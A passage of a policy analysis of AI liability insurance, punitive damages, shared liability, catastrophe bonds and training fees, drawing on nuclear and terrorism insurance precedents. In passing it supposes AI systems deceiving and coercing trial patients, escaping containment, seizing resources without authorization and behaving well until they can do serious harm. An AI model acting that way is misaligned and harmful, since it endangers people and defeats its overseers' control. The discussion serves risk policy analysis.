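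| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Exits rose sharply among small producers and hardly at all among the largest. The small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the lost production, and some of the production that no one took over may have done more harm than good.

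Before the rule, producers leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month, and afterward they abandoned about three. Unplugged wells can leak, and the state may have to plug them. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25% per lease, and by a third among the smaller producers. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

Louisiana, which did not introduce the rule, had no similar jump in exits in 2002, so a national shock is unlikely to explain the Texas results. With Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrinks to 51% and is imprecise. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers, so his data can't show whether newly bonded producers accounted for the fall. The American Economic Association's summary attributes the drop in violations partly to the worst offenders leaving,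 but the study does not measure how much of the improvement came from better practice.

The bonds were also small, covering only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to cover the cost of plugging the average abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states it examined. A mandate can apparently drive out reckless companies and still leave taxpayers with most of the cleanup costs.

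Owners can also pass a liability to someone less able to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to companies with less revenue. The new owners produce similar amounts but are less likely to plug the wells. An AI mandate would need to cover anyone who buys a dangerous model and collect money for future harm before a developer releases a model for public download. Otherwise the developer could close and leave its model in use, as a driller abandons a well.

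Texas is also a limited guide because its smallest producers differ from small AI developers. The smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year, and other companies could take over their wells. A small AI developer could do far more damage, so its exit might prevent more harm, but rivals might not replace a useful product it had offered.

### Trout's two mandates

Trout sets out two possible insurance mandates for AI and argues for the narrower one. His employer, which sells AI insurance, would probably win more customers under the broader one.

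| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | None for the named risks, such as failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons |
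| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Highly rated insurers, but no captive owned by a single developer |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate insurers would compete for business and, as cyber insurers did, wait for claims before learning much about the risk. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. Trout thinks the mandate would push insurers to state clearly which AI losses they cover but would do little for safety.

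Under the narrow mandate, by contrast, insurers might refuse to sell the cover. A few might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars at the 6% to 10% prices quoted earlier, but Trout expects the market to fail well before limits reach $2bn. He would then have developers form a mutual or force insurers into a pool.

His evidence that deep cover works better than shallow cover includes studies of pollution insurance. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce harm. The tank evidence fits his argument poorly, because the average cleanup in Yin and colleagues' study cost only about $125,000. That study shows the value of risk-based pricing, but not that large policy limits make insurers more diligent.

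The effect of a $2bn mandate on θ depends on the developer's wealth. A start-up with $50m has θ = 0.025 for a $2bn loss, and full cover with q = 0.5 would raise θ to 0.5. For a developer with $213bn, the same policy would cut θ from 1 to 0.5. The mandate therefore weakens the richest developers' financial incentive to take care unless the insurer prices their safeguards almost perfectly.

Trout's case for including rich developers therefore rests on what an insurer does besides setting a price. He thinks the race for market share still leads them to take too little care. An insurer could inspect them, refuse cover until they fixed a problem and spread the cost of research across the industry. An insurer with $2bn at stake would plausibly do this, but that is much harder to test than the effect of insolvency.

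Coinsurance would reduce how much insurance weakens incentives. If the policy paid half of each loss up to $4bn, the insurer would still have $2bn at stake, and the rich developer's θ for a $4bn loss would be 0.75 with q at 0.5. A start-up could not pay its half, so the law might have to let it insure more.

### Why a captive is no outside judge

A captive insurer belongs to the company it insures, so paying a $2bn claim makes the group $2bn poorer, as it would without insurance. θ stays at 1 as long as the group can pay.

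If developers could meet an insurance mandate through captives, the mandate would be close to a minimum asset rule, with the money held in a separate company. This could still help victims if the developer failed, provided the captive had real reserves and did not lend them back to the developer.

A captive gives the parent no independent opinion about its risks, because its managers work for the group and are unlikely to refuse cover for a model that the group wants to release. Trout adds that ratings do little to constrain a captive, because it does not sell to other customers. If the parent wanted to take more risk than outsiders thought wise, the captive could cover it and accept a lower rating. The exception is a captive that buys reinsurance, since the reinsurer has its own money at stake and has reason to question the risks.

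Allowing captives would also favor large companies. Google and Microsoft already have them, according to Trout, while smaller developers would have to look for expensive outside cover or go without. He would therefore bar captives owned by a single developer but allow an insurer owned jointly by several.

### Mutuals and forced pools

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Suppose five developers of equal size form one and share its losses equally. If one causes a $2bn accident, each pays $400m. The developer at fault bears a fifth of its own loss even if premiums ignore safety, and θ is 0.2 + 0.8q. Its four rivals each stand to lose $400m, so they have a strong reason to find out what it is doing.

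Developers could also lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done in similar programs. A mutual can spend money on safety research because its owners will benefit, and it returns any surplus to them. Trout says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving their customers' safety involve mutuals.

If developers would not form a mutual, the government could push insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that provides cover the ordinary market will not. Trout treats the pool as a threat to encourage developers to form a mutual. He expects the pool to charge more than a mutual, invest less in preventing losses and have a more hostile relationship with developers. With five developers and outside owners, θ would equal q, since the developer would bear none of the loss as an owner. The pool's advantage is that its money comes from outside the AI industry.

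An accident that frightened customers away from AI would hurt all five developers just when they had to pay for it. They might also share the flaw that caused it and face several claims at once. Insurers in a pool also cover many other industries, so they are more likely to be able to pay.

The nuclear industry uses both a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers liability to the public, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers damage to its members' own plants. The pool, which is Trout's second choice, is therefore the closer precedent for an AI liability mandate.

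Either insurer would probably be the only one selling this cover. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. A monopoly is riskier under negligence, because courts often judge care by what the industry normally does. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could keep its claims down by making sure they all met the usual standard and discouraging any of them from raising it. Trout favors strict liability partly for this reason.

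### Insurers in place of paid certifiers

In July 2026, Weil proposed making insurers responsible for the verification that several bills would assign to independent verification organizations (IVOs). The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess the models, either by hiring the same experts an IVO would use or by paying an independent evaluator. Developers would gain no legal immunity.

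Weil argues that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) earned its reputation in the decades when it answered to fire insurers, before manufacturers began paying for its work. The insurers backed UL because they paid when badly made electrical equipment burned buildings down, so they lost money when its tests were wrong. Supporters of IVOs cite UL as proof that a company can honestly test the products of the firms that pay it, but on Weil's account UL was trusted before manufacturers paid it.

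Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, so the conflict of interest would remain. Suppose an auditor and an insurer each earn $1m a year from a developer that will leave if they insist on the $3m safeguard. The auditor loses nothing by approving the developer without it. The insurer, with $50m at stake, would take on another $2m in expected claims each year, so it would be better off losing the customer than covering it at the old price.

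If the accident were a hundred times less likely, with or without the safeguard, the extra claims would cost the insurer only $20,000 a year on average, so it would have almost as much reason as the auditor to be lenient. Approving the developer would cost it more than its $1m fee only if it had more than $2.5bn at stake. Weil's proposal for rare disasters therefore depends on coverage limits as large as Trout's and an insurer that can afford to pay them.

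Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because no insurer could pay for them either. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep government oversight of those risks. He also expects precautions against ordinary losses to help with larger ones. The Hugging Face intrusion involved weak safeguards and failed containment, and he thinks the worst accidents would involve the same failures.

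### Objections

Insurers may set prices that nobody can justify. At a premium of 10% of the limit, $2bn of cover would cost $200m a year. If the chance of paying out the full limit were 1% a year, expected claims would be only $20m. A mutual could return most of the difference to its members, but they would need the cash to pay the full premium first.

Supporters reply that insurers have previously priced unfamiliar risks well. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year. A government report at the time put it at one in 20,000, and the insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate. The example is encouraging, but it comes from one industry whose machines changed slowly.

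*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that careful developers may also subsidize careless ones. Suppose two developers must each buy $50m of cover, and only one has the safeguard. Fair premiums would be $3m for that developer and $5m for the other, but an insurer that could not tell them apart might charge both $4m. The mandate would prevent the careful developer from refusing to overpay by $1m, and its rival could advertise the same insurance as evidence of safety.

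Compulsory cover might also encourage lawsuits, because victims and their lawyers are more likely to sue someone who can pay. This would move some harm out of the uncharged layer, but would also bring more weak claims. The memo cites research that found no evidence of negligence in half to two-thirds of American malpractice claims.

A more serious objection is that insurers would gain a veto over who may train or release a frontier model. Weil answers that if a developer cannot afford the premium for a risky practice, the system is working. That is right when the premium reflects the risk, but not when an insurer refuses because it does not understand the model or has too little capital to cover another customer. In a mutual, the refusal might come from the applicant's competitors. Trout notes that insurers in the United States are exempt from much federal antitrust law but not from its ban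 on boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. An applicant would also need a quick way to appeal, since a year's delay could be as damaging as a refusal.

High limits would keep out small developers. A 6% premium on $2bn of cover would cost $120m a year, four times the roughly $30m of annual revenue that Trout reported for Mistral. He would exempt companies that are not at the frontier, and suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity. This would protect competition but leave a small developer underinsured if its model is as dangerous as a large one's. Lawmakers could tie the requirement to the model's tested capabilities and subsidize premiums for small companies. Newcomers could then enter the market and still be inspected by insurers, but taxpayers would pay part of the cost of the risk.

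Insurers might also lobby to shrink the liability they cover. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence that insurers had much influence. He adds that courts may award more when a defendant has insurance, although experiments with mock juries have found at most a weak effect. Insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter safety rules, as they did for airbags. But a law that halved damages would cut an insurer's expected claims as much as a safeguard that halved accidents, and it would leave victims to bear more of their losses.

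## Losses too large for any insurer or court

A compulsory policy covers a developer's liabilities only up to the policy limit. Once losses exceed the developer's own assets plus its cover, neither the developer nor the insurer pays for further harm. A developer with $200bn in assets and $2bn of cover has an exposure share θ of about 0.2 for a $1tn loss but 0.04 for a $5tn loss, because it has no exposure to the additional $4tn.

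Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that can release a model in two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1tn in damage. The second is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5tn in damage. The expected harm is $10bn from the first and $50bn from the second. Under strict liability, a developer with $200bn expects to lose $2bn either way, so it chooses the more profitable release.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Weil says the largest insurance policies cover around $10bn. American agencies value a life at about $10m when they write safety rules, so $10bn would cover roughly 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would come to $10tn. Other disasters might leave no working courts to award damages, and human extinction would leave no one to claim them. Weil calls all these harms "practically non-compensable."

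A negligence rule helps a little, because a careful developer owes nothing. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer that has $5bn and might cause a $200bn disaster. The table shows what each safety program would cost the developer under strict liability.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total | Total including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
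| None | 0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence it would move to the advanced one if juries accepted that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50m and owe no damages. On these figures, negligence gives it too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, though Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is significant. That program costs $150m more than the advanced one, and a developer that stops at the advanced one can lose only $25m on average. If juries insisted on the comprehensive program, the developer would go back to the basic one and risk a judgment.

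### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would collect the missing money before the disaster, from developers whose systems cause smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to the ordinary award. In its simplest form the charge is

pH / n,

where p is the chance of the uncompensable harm, H is its size and n is the chance of a near miss that a court can punish. If p is 0.1%, H is $1tn and n is 5%, the charge is $20bn. The developer has a 5% chance of paying it, so on average it pays $1bn, exactly the expected harm that it would otherwise escape. A safeguard that halved p would save it $500m.

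In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some, who fall ill and sue. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done far more damage.

His full formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

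S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected uncompensable harm, which is pH in the example. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. With a single possible near miss, C_P/C_T is 1/n, which gives the simpler formula. The last fraction puts more of the charge on accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe. E_P is an elasticity. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

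American law would block much of this. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that had been careful would not pay them, however large its residual risk. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the near miss did $100m of harm, a ratio of nine to one would allow $900m in punitive damages. The developer's average payment would then be $45m, less than a twentieth of what the formula requires.

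An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), supports Weil. The Court upheld punitive damages of $10m on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all of a catastrophe's potential victims would be outside it. Legislators could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limits.

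Juries would also have to estimate p. If one expert said 0.01% and another 1%, the charge in the example could be from $2bn to $200bn. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a model is capable of each route to catastrophe and how likely it would be to take it. He thinks jurors' errors do little harm if they are unbiased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That reasoning fails when an award is more than the developer can pay. If juries were equally likely to award $2bn and $38bn, the average award would be $20bn, but a developer with $30bn would pay only $16bn on average.

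The formula runs into the same limit when near misses are rare. With pH at $1bn, a developer with $200bn can pay the charge only if n is at least 0.5%. Eight billion lives at $10m each come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected harm of $80bn. Dividing that by an n of 5% gives a charge of $1.6tn, eight times what the developer has.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that accidents related to the worst risks may be difficult to identify, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safeguards. Developers might also work to prevent near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk, a danger that Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Weil's formula guards against this only if the jury knows the true n. A developer that secretly halved n without changing p should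 face a charge of $40bn, but if the jury still used 5% for n, the developer's expected payment would halve even though the catastrophic risk was unchanged.

Hiding a near miss is easier than preventing one. The Hugging Face intrusion, a possible near miss, had an outside victim who could report it. If a developer caught an escaping model inside its own network, there might be no victim to sue and no outsider who knew about the escape. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause. If only one hidden near miss in four came to light, a developer in the example would have to owe a total of $80bn when caught before concealment stopped saving it money.

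### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. He models this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer's policyholders.

Suppose five developers each have $200bn and one causes a $1tn loss. That developer pays $200bn, the other four pay $800bn between them, and the victims are fully compensated. The rule does not change what the developer at fault pays, so its own θ is still 0.2, and it would take more care only if the other four pressed it to. All five together could pay about 6% of a loss as large as the coronavirus pandemic's $16tn.

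The rivals would have reason to apply this pressure. If one developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing such a loss, the other four would face an expected cost of $800m a year, or $200m each. An inspection program that halved the risk would save each of them an expected $100m a year. If the program cost $150m a year, no rival would pay for it alone, but all four would gain by sharing the cost. Friedman expects developers to sign safety agreements, share tools for controlling AI systems and perhaps form mutual insurers.

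He would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. Because these measures track scale, a developer that improved its safeguards without shrinking would owe just as much, unless the formula also included test results.

Competing developers that meet to discuss safety may also use the meetings to limit competition. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would be legal under American antitrust law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption that let developers decide together when a model was safe to release would also let them delay a newcomer's model or agree not to compete on speed. Limiting the exemption to shared test results, security warnings and inspections would reduce this danger.

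Developers would also have a common interest in defeating claims. If one of them faced the $1tn lawsuit, the others would save $800bn if that developer won, so they would have reason to lend it experts and keep quiet about what they knew. Friedman acknowledges that his rule has no effect unless courts find developers liable.

The best precedent for mutual policing is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect their plants and share good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how it once brought about the dismissal of a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator. But most utilities at the time sold electricity in separate territories, so they gained little from one another's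 problems. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they would be much more reluctant to let rivals inspect them.

### The American nuclear system

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already makes American reactor owners pay for each other's accidents. It divides the cost of an accident into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurers | $500m per site |
| Second | Every reactor owner, after the accident | Up to about $158m per reactor |
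| Above both | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) puts the second layer at about $13bn. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum payment per reactor in 2023, so about 95 reactors would now supply roughly $15bn. Owners owe at most about $25m per reactor in any year, so the full amount could take more than six years to arrive. The Act caps liability at the sum of the two layers. It commits Congress to consider further compensation for victims, but sets no amount.

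This system compensates victims much better than it disciplines the owner at fault. After a $10bn accident, insurers would pay $500m and each reactor's owner would pay $100m, so the owner at fault would pay the same as the others, about 1% of the harm. Friedman's rule for AI could instead make the developer at fault use up its own funds first, though he doubts that bankrupting it would always be wise. Nuclear owners also have reason to be careful because an accident can destroy the plant. The reactor damaged at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only about three months. But an AI developer can do great harm to others without losing its computers or its model.

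Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners pay nothing for the harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value in 1990 at about $22m a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 to about $2.3m, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. The value depends on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody can measure well. If a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $200bn of harm, the cap is worth about $1.8m a year to its owner, or $18m if the chance is one in 10,000.

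The government has collected more from the scheme than it has spent on it, as Trout and colleagues note. Defenders cite this surplus, but it is weak evidence because an insurer of rare disasters usually makes money until the disaster happens. European countries contribute public money openly. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700m, the state another €500m and the member countries together €300m, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

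Trout recommends a liability cap for AI developers too, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance. He argues that a cap far above a company's assets need not make it less careful, because insolvency already limits what it can lose. A developer with $50m loses at most $50m in a $1bn accident, whether the law caps its liability at $20bn or sets no cap. If the cap makes insurers willing to cover the developer, its exposure may even rise. He adds that raising the cap far above $200bn would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

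The first argument is sound for small companies, but a fixed cap may not stay above a growing company's assets. Anthropic's cash, counting its share sale, has since passed $200bn. The second argument treats lower activity as purely a drawback. In the earlier deployment model, a developer whose product does more harm than good should reduce its activity to zero, and a cap could keep the product on the market. Trout replies that frontier AI may bring large benefits that developers cannot collect, which would justify keeping premiums affordable, but those benefits are as hard to measure as the risk.

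### The federal terrorism program

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and builders and airlines struggled to operate without cover. Trout and colleagues fear the same could happen after an AI disaster. They think a disaster that caused about $100bn in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew.

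Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share large losses with them. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business that the program covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20%. An insurer with $5bn in those premiums and $11bn in claims would pay a $1bn deductible and $2bn of the remainder, and the government would pay $8bn. Neither the government nor insurers pay for losses above $100bn a year across the whole program.

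The government charges nothing in advance for this protection, though it can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders in general. The price of the top layer therefore doesn't depend on any customer's precautions, and q is zero. That does limited damage with terrorism, because the policyholder is usually the target. An AI developer creates the risk itself, so the same terms would give it free cover for its own conduct. An AI version would need a deductible for the developer as well as the insurer, and a fee that depended on the developer's safeguards.

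Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, which no Secretary has done. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts similar disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can also provide money for these losses. Insurers have long sold catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happened, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go toward the damage. Because the separate company would already hold the money, victims would not depend on the developer's solvency.

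The event that releases the money is called the trigger. A court award is an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly, but choosing one that reliably signals a disaster is difficult. A third possibility is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about who was to blame but spreads the cost of one developer's failure across all developers. The proposal would combine the first two triggers, with the event moving the money into escrow and a court later deciding whether to pay it out.

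The proposal assumes that investors in the bonds would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount for bearing the uncertainty, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the bonds would raise $350m to $500m. Legal requirements and growing confidence might later increase this to between $3bn and $5bn. A $5bn payout would cover only 0.5% of a $1tn loss.

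The coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety. On $100m of bonds, a coupon difference of four percentage points is worth $4m a year. That comes to $20m over five years, too little to justify a $30m safeguard that lasts five years.

Under the proposal, bond prices are also meant to show how dangerous investors think AI is, and a failed sale is meant to serve as a warning. But prices would be hard to interpret. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2% plus a 10% premium for uncertainty, or an expected loss of 4% plus an 8% premium. A sale might also fail because investors who own AI shares would probably lose money on both the shares and the bonds in a disaster. Investors who had bet against technology shares might be more willing to buy. Prices would not include the risk of extinction, because money would be worthless afterward.

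### The state as last insurer

Governments often end up paying for disasters regardless of who is legally liable. Japan set no cap on the liability of the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. After the 2011 accident, the company could not pay, so the government financed the compensation and took control of the company in 2012. A developer that expects this kind of rescue has less to fear from an accident, a problem that Trout calls charity hazard.

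Trout proposes that the government charge for the protection. Developers above a threshold of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, equal in principle to the expected harm that no private insurer could cover. If a run had a 0.1% chance of causing $1tn of such harm, the fee would be $1bn. Developers would pay the same on average as under punitive damages, but they would pay in advance, so nobody would have to find a near miss or win a lawsuit. A developer with $50m could not pay the fee and so could not train the model. Because the fee taxes risk, it would be useful even if the government could never compensate the victims.

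This protection is hard to price. The government once charged reactor owners a fee for similar protection, but based it on each plant's power output, so the only incentive it created was to build smaller reactors. Trout recommends a fee based on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. That would discourage large training runs, but a developer's safeguards would lower its fee only if the estimates of p took them into account.

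Trout would get those estimates from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts are paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so Trout would ignore a developer's answers when setting its fee. They could still exaggerate their rivals' risk, which is one reason he wants a large majority of the experts to be independent. The method rewards people for revealing what they know, so if nobody knows p, it will produce an average of honest guesses.

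Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government tops up private contributions. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers each give $1m, the government adds $12m and the project receives $16m. If one developer gives $4m, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that helps the whole industry, but it also rewards developers that secretly fund each other's projects. The scheme would therefore need rules against collusion.

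### Do ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes?

It would be less worrying that developers don't pay for the largest losses if Weil is right that precautions against insurable losses, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring AI agents, also reduce the worst risks. Charging developers only for ordinary accidents would then still make catastrophes less likely.

The claim is plausible for accidents that begin as ordinary failures and spread. It would be false for a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm, because such a model would cause few small accidents for its developer to learn from. It would also be false if developers cut spending on rare dangers to pay for work that lowered their premiums.

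In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refining processes were safe too, but the precautions that prevent falls and burns had not prevented the explosion.

Wider deployment can cancel the benefit of ordinary precautions. Suppose a safeguard halves insurable losses per user but cuts catastrophic risk per user by only 10%, an elasticity of 0.2. If the developer then signs up 30% more users and risk grows in proportion to use, total catastrophic risk rises by 17%. Any increase in users above about 11% would raise it. If the safeguard had also halved catastrophic risk per user, the same expansion would leave the total 35% lower than before.

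Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI safeguards. Evaluators could begin by testing whether a measure that stops common fraud or intrusions also stops a model that is trying to escape or help build a weapon.

### Why critics turn to direct rules

Some risks fall outside all these tools. Punitive damages require a near miss and a plaintiff. Shared liability and catastrophe bonds work only if the disaster is small enough to pay for and a court or market still functions. A fee on training could apply even to the risk of extinction, but only if the government could estimate that risk and find the developer. A developer abroad, or someone who modifies a model that anyone can download, might never pay it.

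Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make matters worse. A developer that has already caused a ruinous accident may race ahead while the lawsuit is pending, hoping to earn enough to survive the judgment. He considers larger penalties, and personal liability for directors who fail to hire independent investigators, but doubts that these would fully correct this incentive or developers' reluctance to study risks for fear of lawsuits. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, under outside supervision.

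A rule of this kind can apply when no lawsuit could. A regulator that requires a developer to isolate a model before testing its hacking ability does not need to know H, and the rule works even if the developer is bankrupt. But the regulator must know which precautions work, and Weil doubts that governments or developers know this yet. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil does not oppose direct rules, provided the statute says that they leave tort liability in place.
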